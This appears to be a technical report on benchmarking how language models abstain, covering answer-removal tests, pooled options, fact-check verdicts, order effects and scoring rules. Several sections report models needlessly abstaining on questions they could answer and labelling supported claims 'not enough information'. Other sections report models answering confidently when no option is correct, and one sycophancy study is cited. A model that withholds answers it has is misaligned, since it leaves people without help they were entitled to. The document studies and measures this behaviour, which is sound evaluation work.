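The version with "none of the above" as a wrong option can reveal a loss in accuracy that a test would miss if it only used questions where that option is right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on questions with "none of the above" options. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong.

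### Deleting an answer that the model knows

If a model picks a wrong option after the correct one is removed, it may have failed to notice that the correct option was missing, or it may never have known the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) separates these cases by first checking which questions the model can answer. It uses mathematics questions with ten options each from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

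Their procedure was as follows:

1. They screened 1,237 questions with ChatGPT and Gemini, reviewed the suspect ones themselves, and dropped 47 for label errors and 72 because another option could also be correct. That left 1,118.
2. They put each question to the model three times with all ten options and required an answer.
3. They deleted the correct option and asked again three times, now allowing the reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for abstaining. It also told the model to abstain if no option was correct.
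4. They calculated the false-answer rate, the share of questions with no correct option that the model answered anyway. They did so for all the questions and again for those the model had solved in all three of the original runs.

| Model | Accuracy with all ten options | False-answer rate, all questions | False-answer rate, questions solved in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
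| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |

The last two columns are close, so ignorance of the answer explains few of these errors. In two of Kim and Jung's examples, GPT-5-mini calculated an answer, found that it wasn't listed, and chose a different option. In the first, it calculated that an infinite series adds up to about 1.58198, and it chose 1.581 when that was listed. After that option was deleted, it calculated the same sum and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the second, a question about graphs, it calculated an answer of 3 but chose 6 because it concluded that this must be the intended answer.

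The instruction in step 3 affected the false-answer rate much more than the penalty did. Kim and Jung varied both on six models, including GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 5. On the questions it had solved in every run, GPT-5-mini had a false-answer rate of 23.5% when the prompt only gave the scoring rule and permitted abstention. The rate was 21.5% when the prompt said to abstain if unsure, and 12.8% when it said to abstain if no option was correct. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the three rates were 31.2%, 32.5% and 9.1%. Raising the penalty from half a point to 2 points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points.

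Neither result is very surprising. A model that has worked out the answer isn't unsure, so an instruction about being unsure doesn't clearly apply. And if a model is certain that every option is wrong, it should abstain whether the penalty is large or small. The experiment therefore doesn't show that penalties have little effect on a model that is unsure which option is right.

Mathematics questions may also make the models look better than other subjects would. On 340 filtered MMLU questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini's false-answer rate was 46.5%, and 42.2% on the questions it had solved in every run. The MMLU questions had three options left after the deletion instead of nine, so the subject may not be the only cause of the higher rate.

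The design's main gap is that models could not abstain when the correct option was listed. A model that always abstained would have a false-answer rate of zero, and the experiment would not show that it also declined questions it could answer. Measuring this requires the false-abstention rate, which is how often a model abstains when the correct option is listed.

Wilcox and colleagues offered abstention in two versions of their Arctic questions, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average across eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them. ChatGPT Astra went from 63.0% to about 74%, and Claude Fable 5.1 rose by 10.8 points. Testing only the version without the correct option would have made Astra seem very good at noticing that it was missing,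 but Astra declined most questions in both versions.

Their combined score counts correct answers when the right option is present and abstentions when it is missing. Astra had the highest score, 54.1%, but a model that abstained on every question would have scored 50%.

When the correct answer is removed, the remaining wrong options also affect how often models abstain. In the image questions of *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), abstention was nearly perfect only when those options came from unrelated subjects. Easy wrong options can therefore make a model look more reliable than it would be in practice, where the alternatives are usually plausible.

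### Pooling the options of several questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes existing questions harder without writing new options. It combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image, video or topic into one shuffled list. The model has to match each question to an option and can use each option only once. For five questions with four options each, the list has 20 entries.

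Pooling greatly reduces the success of blind guessing. If the questions are separate, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 ways to answer all five. In the pool, a guesser has 20 choices for the first question, 19 for the next, and so on down to 16, which makes 1,860,480. With N questions and M options in the pool, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is

(M − N)! / M!

In this example, the guessing floor for the whole group falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million. For a single question, it falls from 1/4 to 1/20.

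Eltahir and colleagues converted eight benchmarks and tested eighteen models on them. Most of the models were asked to answer without reasoning first, and the others ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. The table shows some of the results on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages.

| Model | Separate questions | Pooled | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
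| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 78.7% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points |

They call the lost accuracy the elimination credit. They reason that a model that recognises the right answer will find it in either list, while a model that picks it only because the other three look worse may prefer an option borrowed from another question. The credit was generally larger for weaker models, and pooling changed some rankings. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was ahead of Google's Gemma 3 12B on separate questions but behind it after pooling.

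To test whether a long list is harder to read for reasons unrelated to elimination, Eltahir and colleagues kept the number of options the same but replaced every wrong one with a correct answer from another group of questions. Five open models averaged 75.8% accuracy on separate questions, 59.6% in the ordinary pool and 84.2% in this unrelated pool. The longer list therefore lowered accuracy only when the extra options were plausible.

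The name "elimination credit" still implies that pooling causes a loss because the model had been eliminating options. But a model that judges each option on its merits can also do worse, because it sometimes misjudges a plausible option and pooling adds 16 more options to judge. The loss shows that the separate questions were easier, but doesn't prove that the model had been answering them by elimination.

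Increasing the group size from three questions to six also lowered the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly, from 34.8% to 9.0%. Its accuracy per question fell only from 69.5% to 63.9%, so most of the drop came from needing more correct answers per group.

### The same questions in different formats

Pooling can also measure abstention. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct options for two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and told the model to write "none" for any question whose answer was missing. This left 600 questions without a correct option and 900 with one. Since they knew which options they had deleted, they could score the responses without a human or model judge.

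Models with similar accuracy could differ widely in how often they abstained. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each answered about 75% of the 900 answerable questions correctly. On the other 600, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a false answer 27.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 69.8%. Seven of the eight open models did so at least 87% of the time.

Eltahir and colleagues then asked the same questions one at a time, with the same answers deleted, which left three substantive options per question. In one version they instructed the model to write "none" if the answer was missing, and in the other they added a fourth option that read "None of these answers is correct."

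| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, separate with instruction | False answers, separate with printed option | False abstentions, pooled | False abstentions, separate with printed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
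| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 2.6% | 13.1% |

A false-answer rate means little unless the question format is reported with it. Qwen3-8B answered almost every unanswerable question both in the pool and when only the instructions permitted abstention, but fewer than half when an option to abstain was printed. The format can also reverse a comparison between models, since Qwen3-8B gave more false answers than Gemma 3 27B in the pool but fewer with the printed option.

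Some of the improvement from printing the option may be due to chance. A model that picked at random from the four choices would abstain on a quarter of the questions, for a false-answer rate of 75% and a false-abstention rate of 25%. When "none" appears only in the instructions, a model that ignores it never abstains by accident. Random abstentions are equally likely on answerable and unanswerable questions, which is one reason to look at both rates.

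The printed option lowered the false-answer rate of all eleven models tested on QuALITY and raised the false-abstention rate of ten. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the percentage changes correspond to about 95 fewer false answers and 113 more false abstentions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than a lost correct one.

Rewording the instruction in the pooled version changed the false-answer rates of five open models by less than 3 points. The dataset mattered more, with Gemini 3.8 Flash's pooled rate at 17% on QuALITY, 31% on MMLU-Pro and 38% on GPQA. Reports of a false-answer rate should therefore also give the dataset, the exact way models could decline and the false-abstention rate.

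### When answer removal leaves the answer behind

Answer removal relies on the gold label more than any other set-up does. If a dataset wrongly records "light" as the answer to the radiator question, deleting "light" leaves the correct answer, "heat", on the list. The scorer then marks a model wrong for picking "heat" and gives it credit for abstaining, even though a correct option remains.

A second valid option has the same effect even if the label is right. Kim and Jung give the example of a question that asks for the ratio of toucans to parrots in a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The labelled answer is "1:04", but "15:60" is also an option, so a model can still give a correct ratio after the labelled answer is deleted.

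These faults can add up to a large error. If all 119 questions that Kim and Jung dropped still had a correct option after the deletion, a model that answered those correctly and declined the rest would have a false-answer rate of 9.6% despite making no mistakes. GPT-5's rate fell from 17.5% to 11.6% after the filtering, which implies that it had answered roughly 87 of the 119 dropped questions, a far higher share than among the questions that remained.

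Restricting the test to questions that a model solved in every run partly protects against wrong labels. If the label is "light" and the model answers "heat", the scorer marks the answer wrong in the original version, so the question never enters the restricted set. The restriction doesn't help with the toucan question, because a model can choose "1:04" every time it is listed and "15:60" when it isn't, and the scorer will count the second answer as an error.

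Pooling can also leave a correct answer among the options, because an option from one question may fit another. Eltahir and colleagues asked three models to look for extra correct options in the QuALITY pools. At least two of the three found one for 113 of the 1,500 questions. In 77 cases it was an option marked wrong in the dataset, and in 36 it was the answer to a different question. After dropping every group with such a question, they still found a gap of 44 points between the false-answer rates of Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so these faults don't explain the difference between the two models.

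A tester who doesn't have time to check every question can start with those where several strong models choose the same option after the correct one is deleted. Their agreement may mean that a remaining option is also correct, although the models may all have made the same plausible mistake.

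## Using true-false and support-refute questions

In a true-false question, the model judges a single statement, so a tester can write the question from any well-sourced fact without inventing wrong options that might turn out to be correct. The main drawback is that blind guessing gets half of the answers right. In a support-refute question, the model judges a statement against a passage of evidence. Some studies count "not enough information" as abstention, although it is often the correct answer.

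### The verdicts in FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC

FEVER, a 2018 dataset that uses Wikipedia as evidence, established the three-verdict scheme of supported, refuted and not enough information. SciFact adapted the scheme to science. It pairs claims written by experts with the abstracts of research papers (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026, *DEEPSCIVERIFY*). If an abstract contains evidence about a claim, SciFact records which sentences provide it and whether they support or contradict the claim; if there are no such sentences, the claim has no label, which amounts to "not enough information" (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026, *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*).

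AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from fact-checking organisations, each with questions about it and answers found on the web. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) lists the dataset's four verdicts as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. The fourth is for claims with evidence on both sides.

In all three datasets, "not enough information" describes the evidence, not whether the claim is doubtful or the person judging it is unsure. A claim can therefore have one verdict when checked against an abstract and another when checked against the full paper.

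### Insufficient evidence and abstention

The claim "A radiator gives off heat" shows the difference.

| Evidence supplied | Correct reply | What a reply of "not enough information" would be |
|---|---|---|
| "Hot water flows through the radiator and warms the room." | Supported | An error, or an abstention by a model that is unsure |
| "The radiator is made of cast iron." | Not enough information | A correct verdict |
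| None, and the model may use its own knowledge | True | An abstention |

Suppose two models judge the claim with each of the two passages. Model R correctly answers "supported" for the first and "not enough information" for the second. Model S gets both wrong. It answers "not enough information" for the first because it misses the evidence, and "supported" for the second because it relies on background knowledge that radiators give off heat.

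If the scorer counts every "not enough information" as an abstention and checks the other replies against the truth of the claim, the two models get identical results. The claim is true, and each model abstained once and answered once, so each has 50% coverage and 100% selective accuracy. To tell the models apart, the scorer has to compare each reply with the correct verdict for that passage. The tester can also offer a separate reply for uncertainty, such as "I can't tell whether the evidence settles this".

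Bakke and Heggelund's results show that the meaning of a "not enough evidence" verdict can change greatly depending on whether the model is given evidence. They tested the small model Llama 3.1 8B on 500 AVeriTeC claims. When it relied on memory, it chose "not enough evidence" for 47% of them. A system that gave the same model search results chose that verdict for only 2.4%. The first figure mostly reflects the model's stored knowledge or its tendency to abstain, while the second reflects how it interpreted the search results. According to *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), the dataset labels 7.0% of these claims "not enough evidence". That is a fair standard for the second figure but not for the first, because the labels describe evidence that the model didn't see when it relied on memory.

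*Beyond Verdicts* (2026) reports "not enough information" replies as abstentions in a test where every claim was false or misleading. The expected verdict was always "incorrect", but a "not enough information" reply could still have been right if the evidence given to the model was not enough to judge the claim.

A tester can create claims whose correct answer is "not enough information" by removing the evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) prepared two packets for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. One mixed the dataset's evidence with passages written for other claims, and the other contained only the unrelated passages. Given only the unrelated passages, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Pavlíček and colleagues don't treat all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have known the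 answer from its training.

### How verdicts differ between models

Pavlíček and colleagues found that, with the evidence provided, a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger models declined to decide much more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues found that two of three small open models were similarly overcautious. They combined claims from SciFact and from CliniFact, a dataset of clinical research claims, and gave each model the five sentences from the source text that a search ranked most relevant. The correct verdict was "not enough evidence" for 50.4% of the 2,035 claims. Qwen3 8B gave that verdict for 63.9%, Llama 3.1 8B for 60.0% and Mistral 7B for 48.2%.

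Qwen3 labeled 289 of the 858 supported claims "not enough evidence." For a few of these, the search may have returned five sentences that were in fact insufficient, since it missed all of the relevant sentences for 6% of the SciFact claims used to tune it. Mistral's overall rate of "not enough evidence" labels was close to the correct rate only because its errors offset each other. It missed about a fifth of the claims that had too little evidence and wrongly applied the label to about 160 others.

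The study can't fully separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the dataset. All of its "not enough evidence" claims came from CliniFact and all of its contradicted claims came from SciFact, so a model that is less accurate on clinical claims could appear to have trouble with the "not enough evidence" verdict.

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried combining each language model with a smaller classifier and returning "not enough evidence" whenever the two disagreed. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Disagreement between two models may be a good reason to abstain, but it doesn't show that the text lacks the answer.

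Sadeghi and colleagues compared four larger models on 565 claims from SCitance, a dataset derived from SciFact whose claims are sentences that cite a paper. The models received only the cited paper's abstract. Recall is the share of claims with a given correct verdict that a model identifies. GPT-4 had the most even recall across verdicts, at 81% for supported claims, 86% for contradicted claims and 74% for claims with not enough information.

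GPT-5.4 was better at recognising insufficient evidence (81%) but identified only 62% of supported claims and labelled another 33% "not enough information". Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, identified 81% of supported claims and 90% of contradicted ones, but only 56% of those with insufficient evidence, and it labelled 34% of that last group as supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash made both kinds of mistake, labelling 29% of supported claims "not enough information" and recognising 61% of claims with insufficient evidence.

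Sadeghi and colleagues call GPT-5.4 conservative and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overconfident. The models may instead apply different standards for what counts as support, since an abstract often confirms only part of a sentence that cites the paper. The results don't show whether GPT-5.4 was unsure or was confident that the abstract didn't provide enough support. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models judging claims too rarely choose verdicts that take neither side, so caution is not a general tendency.

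### Medical statements with UNKNOWN as a reply

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, turned medical multiple-choice questions into true-false ones by asking about each option separately. They used 1,000 questions each from MedReason and MedQA, which gave about 4,000 statements per dataset. In one version the model had to reply TRUE or FALSE, and in the other it could also reply UNKNOWN. For MedReason, they ran a further test that supplied a written chain of medical reasoning and told the model to use nothing else.

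| Test | Model | Accuracy without UNKNOWN | Accuracy with UNKNOWN | Selective accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedReason, from memory | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| MedReason, from memory | DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| MedReason, reasoning supplied | GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| MedReason, reasoning supplied | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
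| MedQA, from memory | GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| MedQA, from memory | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% | 86.9% | 86.9% | 100.0% |

Three of every four statements are false, so a model that always replied FALSE would score about 75%, which makes the accuracy figures less impressive. When answering from memory, DeepSeek-R1 got 13% to 16% of the statements wrong but almost never answered UNKNOWN.

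Ranjan and colleagues conclude that models abstain selectively when they have structured evidence and that these abstentions reflect genuine uncertainty. The results in the table are more mixed. With the reasoning supplied, GPT-5.5 abstained on 3.2% of the statements and its accuracy fell by 2.7 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 84% of its abstentions replaced a correct answer. Its usual accuracy is 95.6%, so it did tend to abstain on harder statements, but it lost about five correct answers for each error it avoided. DeepSeek-R1's figures are similar. These estimates are rough because answers also change between prompts. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 1.1 points with the new prompt, although it never abstained.

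Some of the lost answers may not have been mistakes. If the supplied reasoning didn't cover an option, UNKNOWN was the right verdict, though the scorer counted it as a missed answer. The instructions could also be ambiguous. One of the study's prompts defines FALSE as "contradicted or not supported" and UNKNOWN as something the model can't infer confidently, so a statement that the reasoning never mentions fits both definitions.

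### Adding "Unknown" to true-false questions

The largest reported effect of an abstention option comes from *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, by Zipeng Ling and colleagues. They gave three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 500 questions from each of six datasets, with and without an "Unknown" option. The table shows averages over the three models.

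| Dataset | Format | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | True-false | 72.3% | 43.4% | 50.1% |
| FOLIO | True-false | 86.4% | 75.5% | 19.0% |
| LogiQA | Multiple choice | 64.6% | 62.5% | 5.5% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 85.1% | 84.8% | 1.9% |
| MedQA | Multiple choice | 91.4% | 88.9% | 1.4% |
| ARC | Multiple choice | 97.0% | 96.9% | 0.5% |

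On the two true-false datasets, the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points, compared with 1.2 points on the multiple-choice datasets. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4-nano, which abstained on 69.4% of the FLD questions.

The true-false questions test logical deduction rather than factual recall. In FLD, the model gets artificial facts, such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness", and judges whether a conclusion follows. FOLIO questions have the same form but use more natural sentences. The results therefore don't show that an "Unknown" option would have a similar effect on a statement such as "A radiator gives off heat". The models Ranjan and colleagues tested judged medical statements from memory and abstained on at most 2.1% of them, but those models were also larger.

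Ling and colleagues ran several further tests to find the cause:

- Relabelling the replies as A, B and C changed abstention by at most 6.3 points, so the use of words instead of letters wasn't responsible.
- Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed it by at most 6.2 points. One model explained that it chose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.
- When the correct verdict really was "Unknown", the models chose it 85.1% of the time, so they weren't choosing it indiscriminately.
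- When they asked the models why they had abstained, the models almost always said that the question had no answer, not that it was too hard for them.
- Among open models from Google's Gemma family, training to follow instructions raised abstention in the smaller models but had little effect in the larger ones.

Ling and colleagues then removed the "Unknown" option from the questions on which the models had abstained and required an answer. The models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the extra option triggers much of the abstention and that models decline questions they can solve.

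### How many of those abstentions were mistakes

Some of the correct answers on the rerun were probably lucky guesses. Let *a* be the share of questions whose answers the models knew, and suppose they guessed the rest and got half of those right. Then

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66

which gives *a* = 0.32. Out of 100 abstentions, the models knew the answer in 32 cases and guessed in 68, and half of those guesses were right. Ling and colleagues do the same calculation in an appendix and put the share of needless abstentions at about one in three or somewhat higher. On this estimate, most of the abstentions were on questions where the model would have been guessing, and declining those may have been reasonable. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where abstention was highest, accuracy on the rerun was 52.5%, which implies that it knew only 5% of the answers.

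The true share could be even lower, because the rerun included a follow-up message that helped the models by telling them to pay more attention and that the answer could be worked out. Adding the "Unknown" option to the original run lowered accuracy by 19.8 points, and the models chose it on 34.5% of the questions. If the option changed no other answers, the models had originally answered about 57% of those questions correctly. By the same formula, they knew the answers to about 15% of them.

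The abstentions also made the remaining answers more reliable. Without "Unknown", the models were right on 79% of the true-false questions. With it, they were right on 91% of those they answered.

Some of these replies may not have been abstentions. Models given the FLD prompt had to decide whether the conclusion was "logically true, false, or undetermined given the facts". "Undetermined" is a claim about the facts, like "not enough information", and a model can give it confidently and be wrong. This would explain why the models answered that the questions had no answer, and why the effect was small on multiple-choice questions, where "Unknown" can hardly be correct. The random-word test doesn't rule this out, because its prompts still mentioned "undetermined" or "uncertain", and a model that reached that conclusion could express it only by answering "Cerulean".

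An example in the study shows how this can happen. The premises imply that a man called Jack is human and that he is either a human or a phone, so the statement that he is an iPhone is false. GPT-5.4-nano did not infer that being human ruled out being a phone, so it concluded that the premises didn't settle the matter and replied "Uncertain". When it had to choose between true and false, it correctly replied "False". Ling and colleagues treat this as the model withholding an answer it had, but its reasoning never showed that the statement was false.

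The calculation above would also be unreliable if the model tends to answer "False" when it finds no proof. If most of the abstentions were on false statements, that tendency alone could raise accuracy on the rerun above 50%.

The effect may not be the same size in the public versions of these models either. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted by a partner company and say these performed very differently from the public ones.

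### Balanced verdicts and negated claims

An unbalanced set of claims can reward a model for never using one of the verdicts. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* describes a system for AVeriTeC that dropped "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" because they applied to only 7.0% and 7.6% of the development claims. Versions limited to "supported" and "refuted" scored 70% to 74%, while one that used all four verdicts scored 41.5%. To measure how well a model recognises insufficient evidence, a tester needs about as many claims with insufficient evidence as of the other kinds, and should report recall for each verdict. The claims for each verdict should also come from the same sources, which a tester can ensure by presenting every claim once with relevant evidence and once without it.

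Using equal numbers of true and false claims prevents a model from raising its score by always agreeing. Pairing each claim with its negation also shows whether the model's errors come from ignorance or from a habit of agreeing, which equal numbers alone can't show.

| "A radiator gives off heat" | "A radiator does not give off heat" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | Both right |
| False | True | Consistent but wrong |
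| True | True | Agrees with both |
| False | False | Rejects both |

When each claim is paired with its negation, a model that always agrees gets 50% of the individual claims right but never gets both claims in a pair right. Scoring by pairs also lowers the expected score from blind guessing from 50% to 25%. In a support-refute test, negating the claim should turn "supported" into "refuted" and the reverse. "Not enough information" should stay the same, since a passage that doesn't settle a claim doesn't settle its negation either.

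The negation has to reverse the truth of the claim. "Some metals are magnetic" and "Some metals are not magnetic" are both true, so they don't form a valid pair. Some original claims should also be false, so that their negations are true. Otherwise, a model could identify the false claims by the word "not". SCitance has this weakness because GPT-3.5 created its contradicted claims by negating citation sentences. The models' high recall on those claims may be partly due to the wording.

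Averaging over both orders can hide a model's tendency to answer "true". In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), models answered a question about two sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype, and then answered it again with the sentences swapped. Qwen3.5-9B replied "true" both times. It therefore appeared to favour the stereotype completely in one order and not at all in the other, so its average looked neutral.

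### Listing the verdicts in every order

Two verdicts can appear in 2 orders, three in 6 and four in 24. With three verdicts, rotation, which moves every option along by the same number of places, covers only 3 of the 6 orders. The list is short enough that a tester can usually run all 6.

Direct measurements of the effect of verdict order are hard to find, and the ones described here don't use FEVER, SciFact or AVeriTeC. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) report the most complete one in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*. They had models judge, in 71 Japanese problems, whether a conclusion followed from some premises, contradicted them or did neither, and they listed the three verdicts in all six orders. The table shows the results for Swallow 8B, a small Japanese model.

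| Order of verdicts | Accuracy | Recall, entailment | Recall, contradiction | Recall, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, contradiction, neutral | 61.9% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 60.5% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Contradiction, entailment, neutral | 22.5% | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| Contradiction, neutral, entailment | 59.1% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Neutral, entailment, contradiction | 60.5% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
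| Neutral, contradiction, entailment | 64.7% | 100% | 38% | 5% |

Swallow 8B's accuracy was close to 60% in five of the six orders, but in four of those five it did little more than answer "entailment". That verdict was correct for 42 of the 71 problems, so always giving it would have scored 59.2%. If the set had contained equal numbers of each verdict, the model's accuracy would have been much lower, and the "contradiction, neutral, entailment" order would have stood out as the best. The set had only eight contradictions, so one problem changes the contradiction column by 12 or 13 points. GPT-4o and a larger version of Swallow gave more balanced verdicts.

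Reversing the order of the options can also show whether a model prefers a word or a position. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports models' answers to true-false statements about images, with "true" listed first and then second. LLaVA-1.5-7B favoured the word "true", choosing it for 74% of the statements when it was listed first and 98.5% when it was listed second. LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the first position. It chose option A for 79% of the statements in the first order and 85% in the second, and only 36% of its answers kept the same meaning. Idefics2-8B gave the same true-or-false answer in both orders for 93% of the statements. All three models are small, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effects are in current leading models.

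Order mostly has less effect on newer models. When Ling and colleagues moved "Unknown" among the three positions, abstention changed by at most 4.1 points. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users, listing a verdict first raised its share of the initial replies by only 2.1 points on average. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23.3 points when the replies were "yes" and "no", so testers still need to check each model even when the average effect is small.

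Testers can use fewer queries by choosing the order of the verdicts at random for each claim, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does with the letters for entailment, neutral and contradiction. This keeps a preference for one letter from consistently favouring one verdict. But each claim appears in only one order, so the tester can't tell which replies would have changed in a different order. If there are several evidence passages, their order should stay fixed when the verdicts are reordered, because rearranging the passages could also change the reply.

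## Scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions

A test that allows abstention gives three main counts for each model: correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. To combine them in one score, the tester has to decide how bad an error is compared with an abstention, and that decision can change which model scores higher. Suppose models A and B each get the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
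|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 45% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Selective accuracy | 60% | 90% |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers instead of abstaining, and selective accuracy is the share of answered questions that it gets right. Selective risk is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong, which is 40% for A and 10% for B. Ordinary accuracy favours A because it counts B's 50 abstentions as failures. Selective accuracy favours B, but it can't be used alone to rank models either, because a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 99 would score 100%.

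### Chow's rule

One common scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty for an error. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct is above a threshold t, which depends on the penalty. Setting the threshold at t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

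To see why, suppose a model has probability p of being correct. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score exactly when p is greater than t. C. K. Chow published the general form of this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it.

At t = 0.75, A scores (60 − 3 × 40)/100 = −0.60 and B scores (45 − 3 × 5)/100 = 0.30. The table shows how the comparison changes with the threshold.

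| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.00 |

The models tie at t = 0.30. A has 15 more correct answers and 35 more errors than B, so its 50 additional answers are worth having only if 30% accuracy is acceptable.

Averaged over all questions, the score equals

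coverage × (selective accuracy − t)/(1 − t)

A model that always abstains scores 0, and any other model scores above 0 only if its selective accuracy exceeds t. A therefore scores below 0 once t passes 0.60, and B once t passes 0.90.

Studies use different scales for the same rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reward abstentions instead of penalising errors, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shrinks both the reward and the penalty. These are the values at t = 0.75:

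| Scale | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.825 | 0.75 |
| Shrunken penalty | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.075 | 0 |

At any single threshold, all three scales rank models the same way. Averages over several thresholds can give different rankings, because the penalty scale gives errors at high thresholds much more weight.

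### The risk-coverage curve

A and B could be the same model with different levels of caution. Suppose the tester makes the model answer all 100 questions, ranks the answers by confidence and keeps only the most confident ones.

| Answers kept | Correct | Wrong | Selective risk | Score at t = 0.30 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 1 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
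| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 55 | 20 | 27% | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.25 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0.43 | −0.60 | −3.00 |

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The threshold t determines which point on the curve is best. Of the four points here, keeping 75 answers is best at t = 0.30, keeping 50 at t = 0.75, and keeping 25 at t = 0.90.

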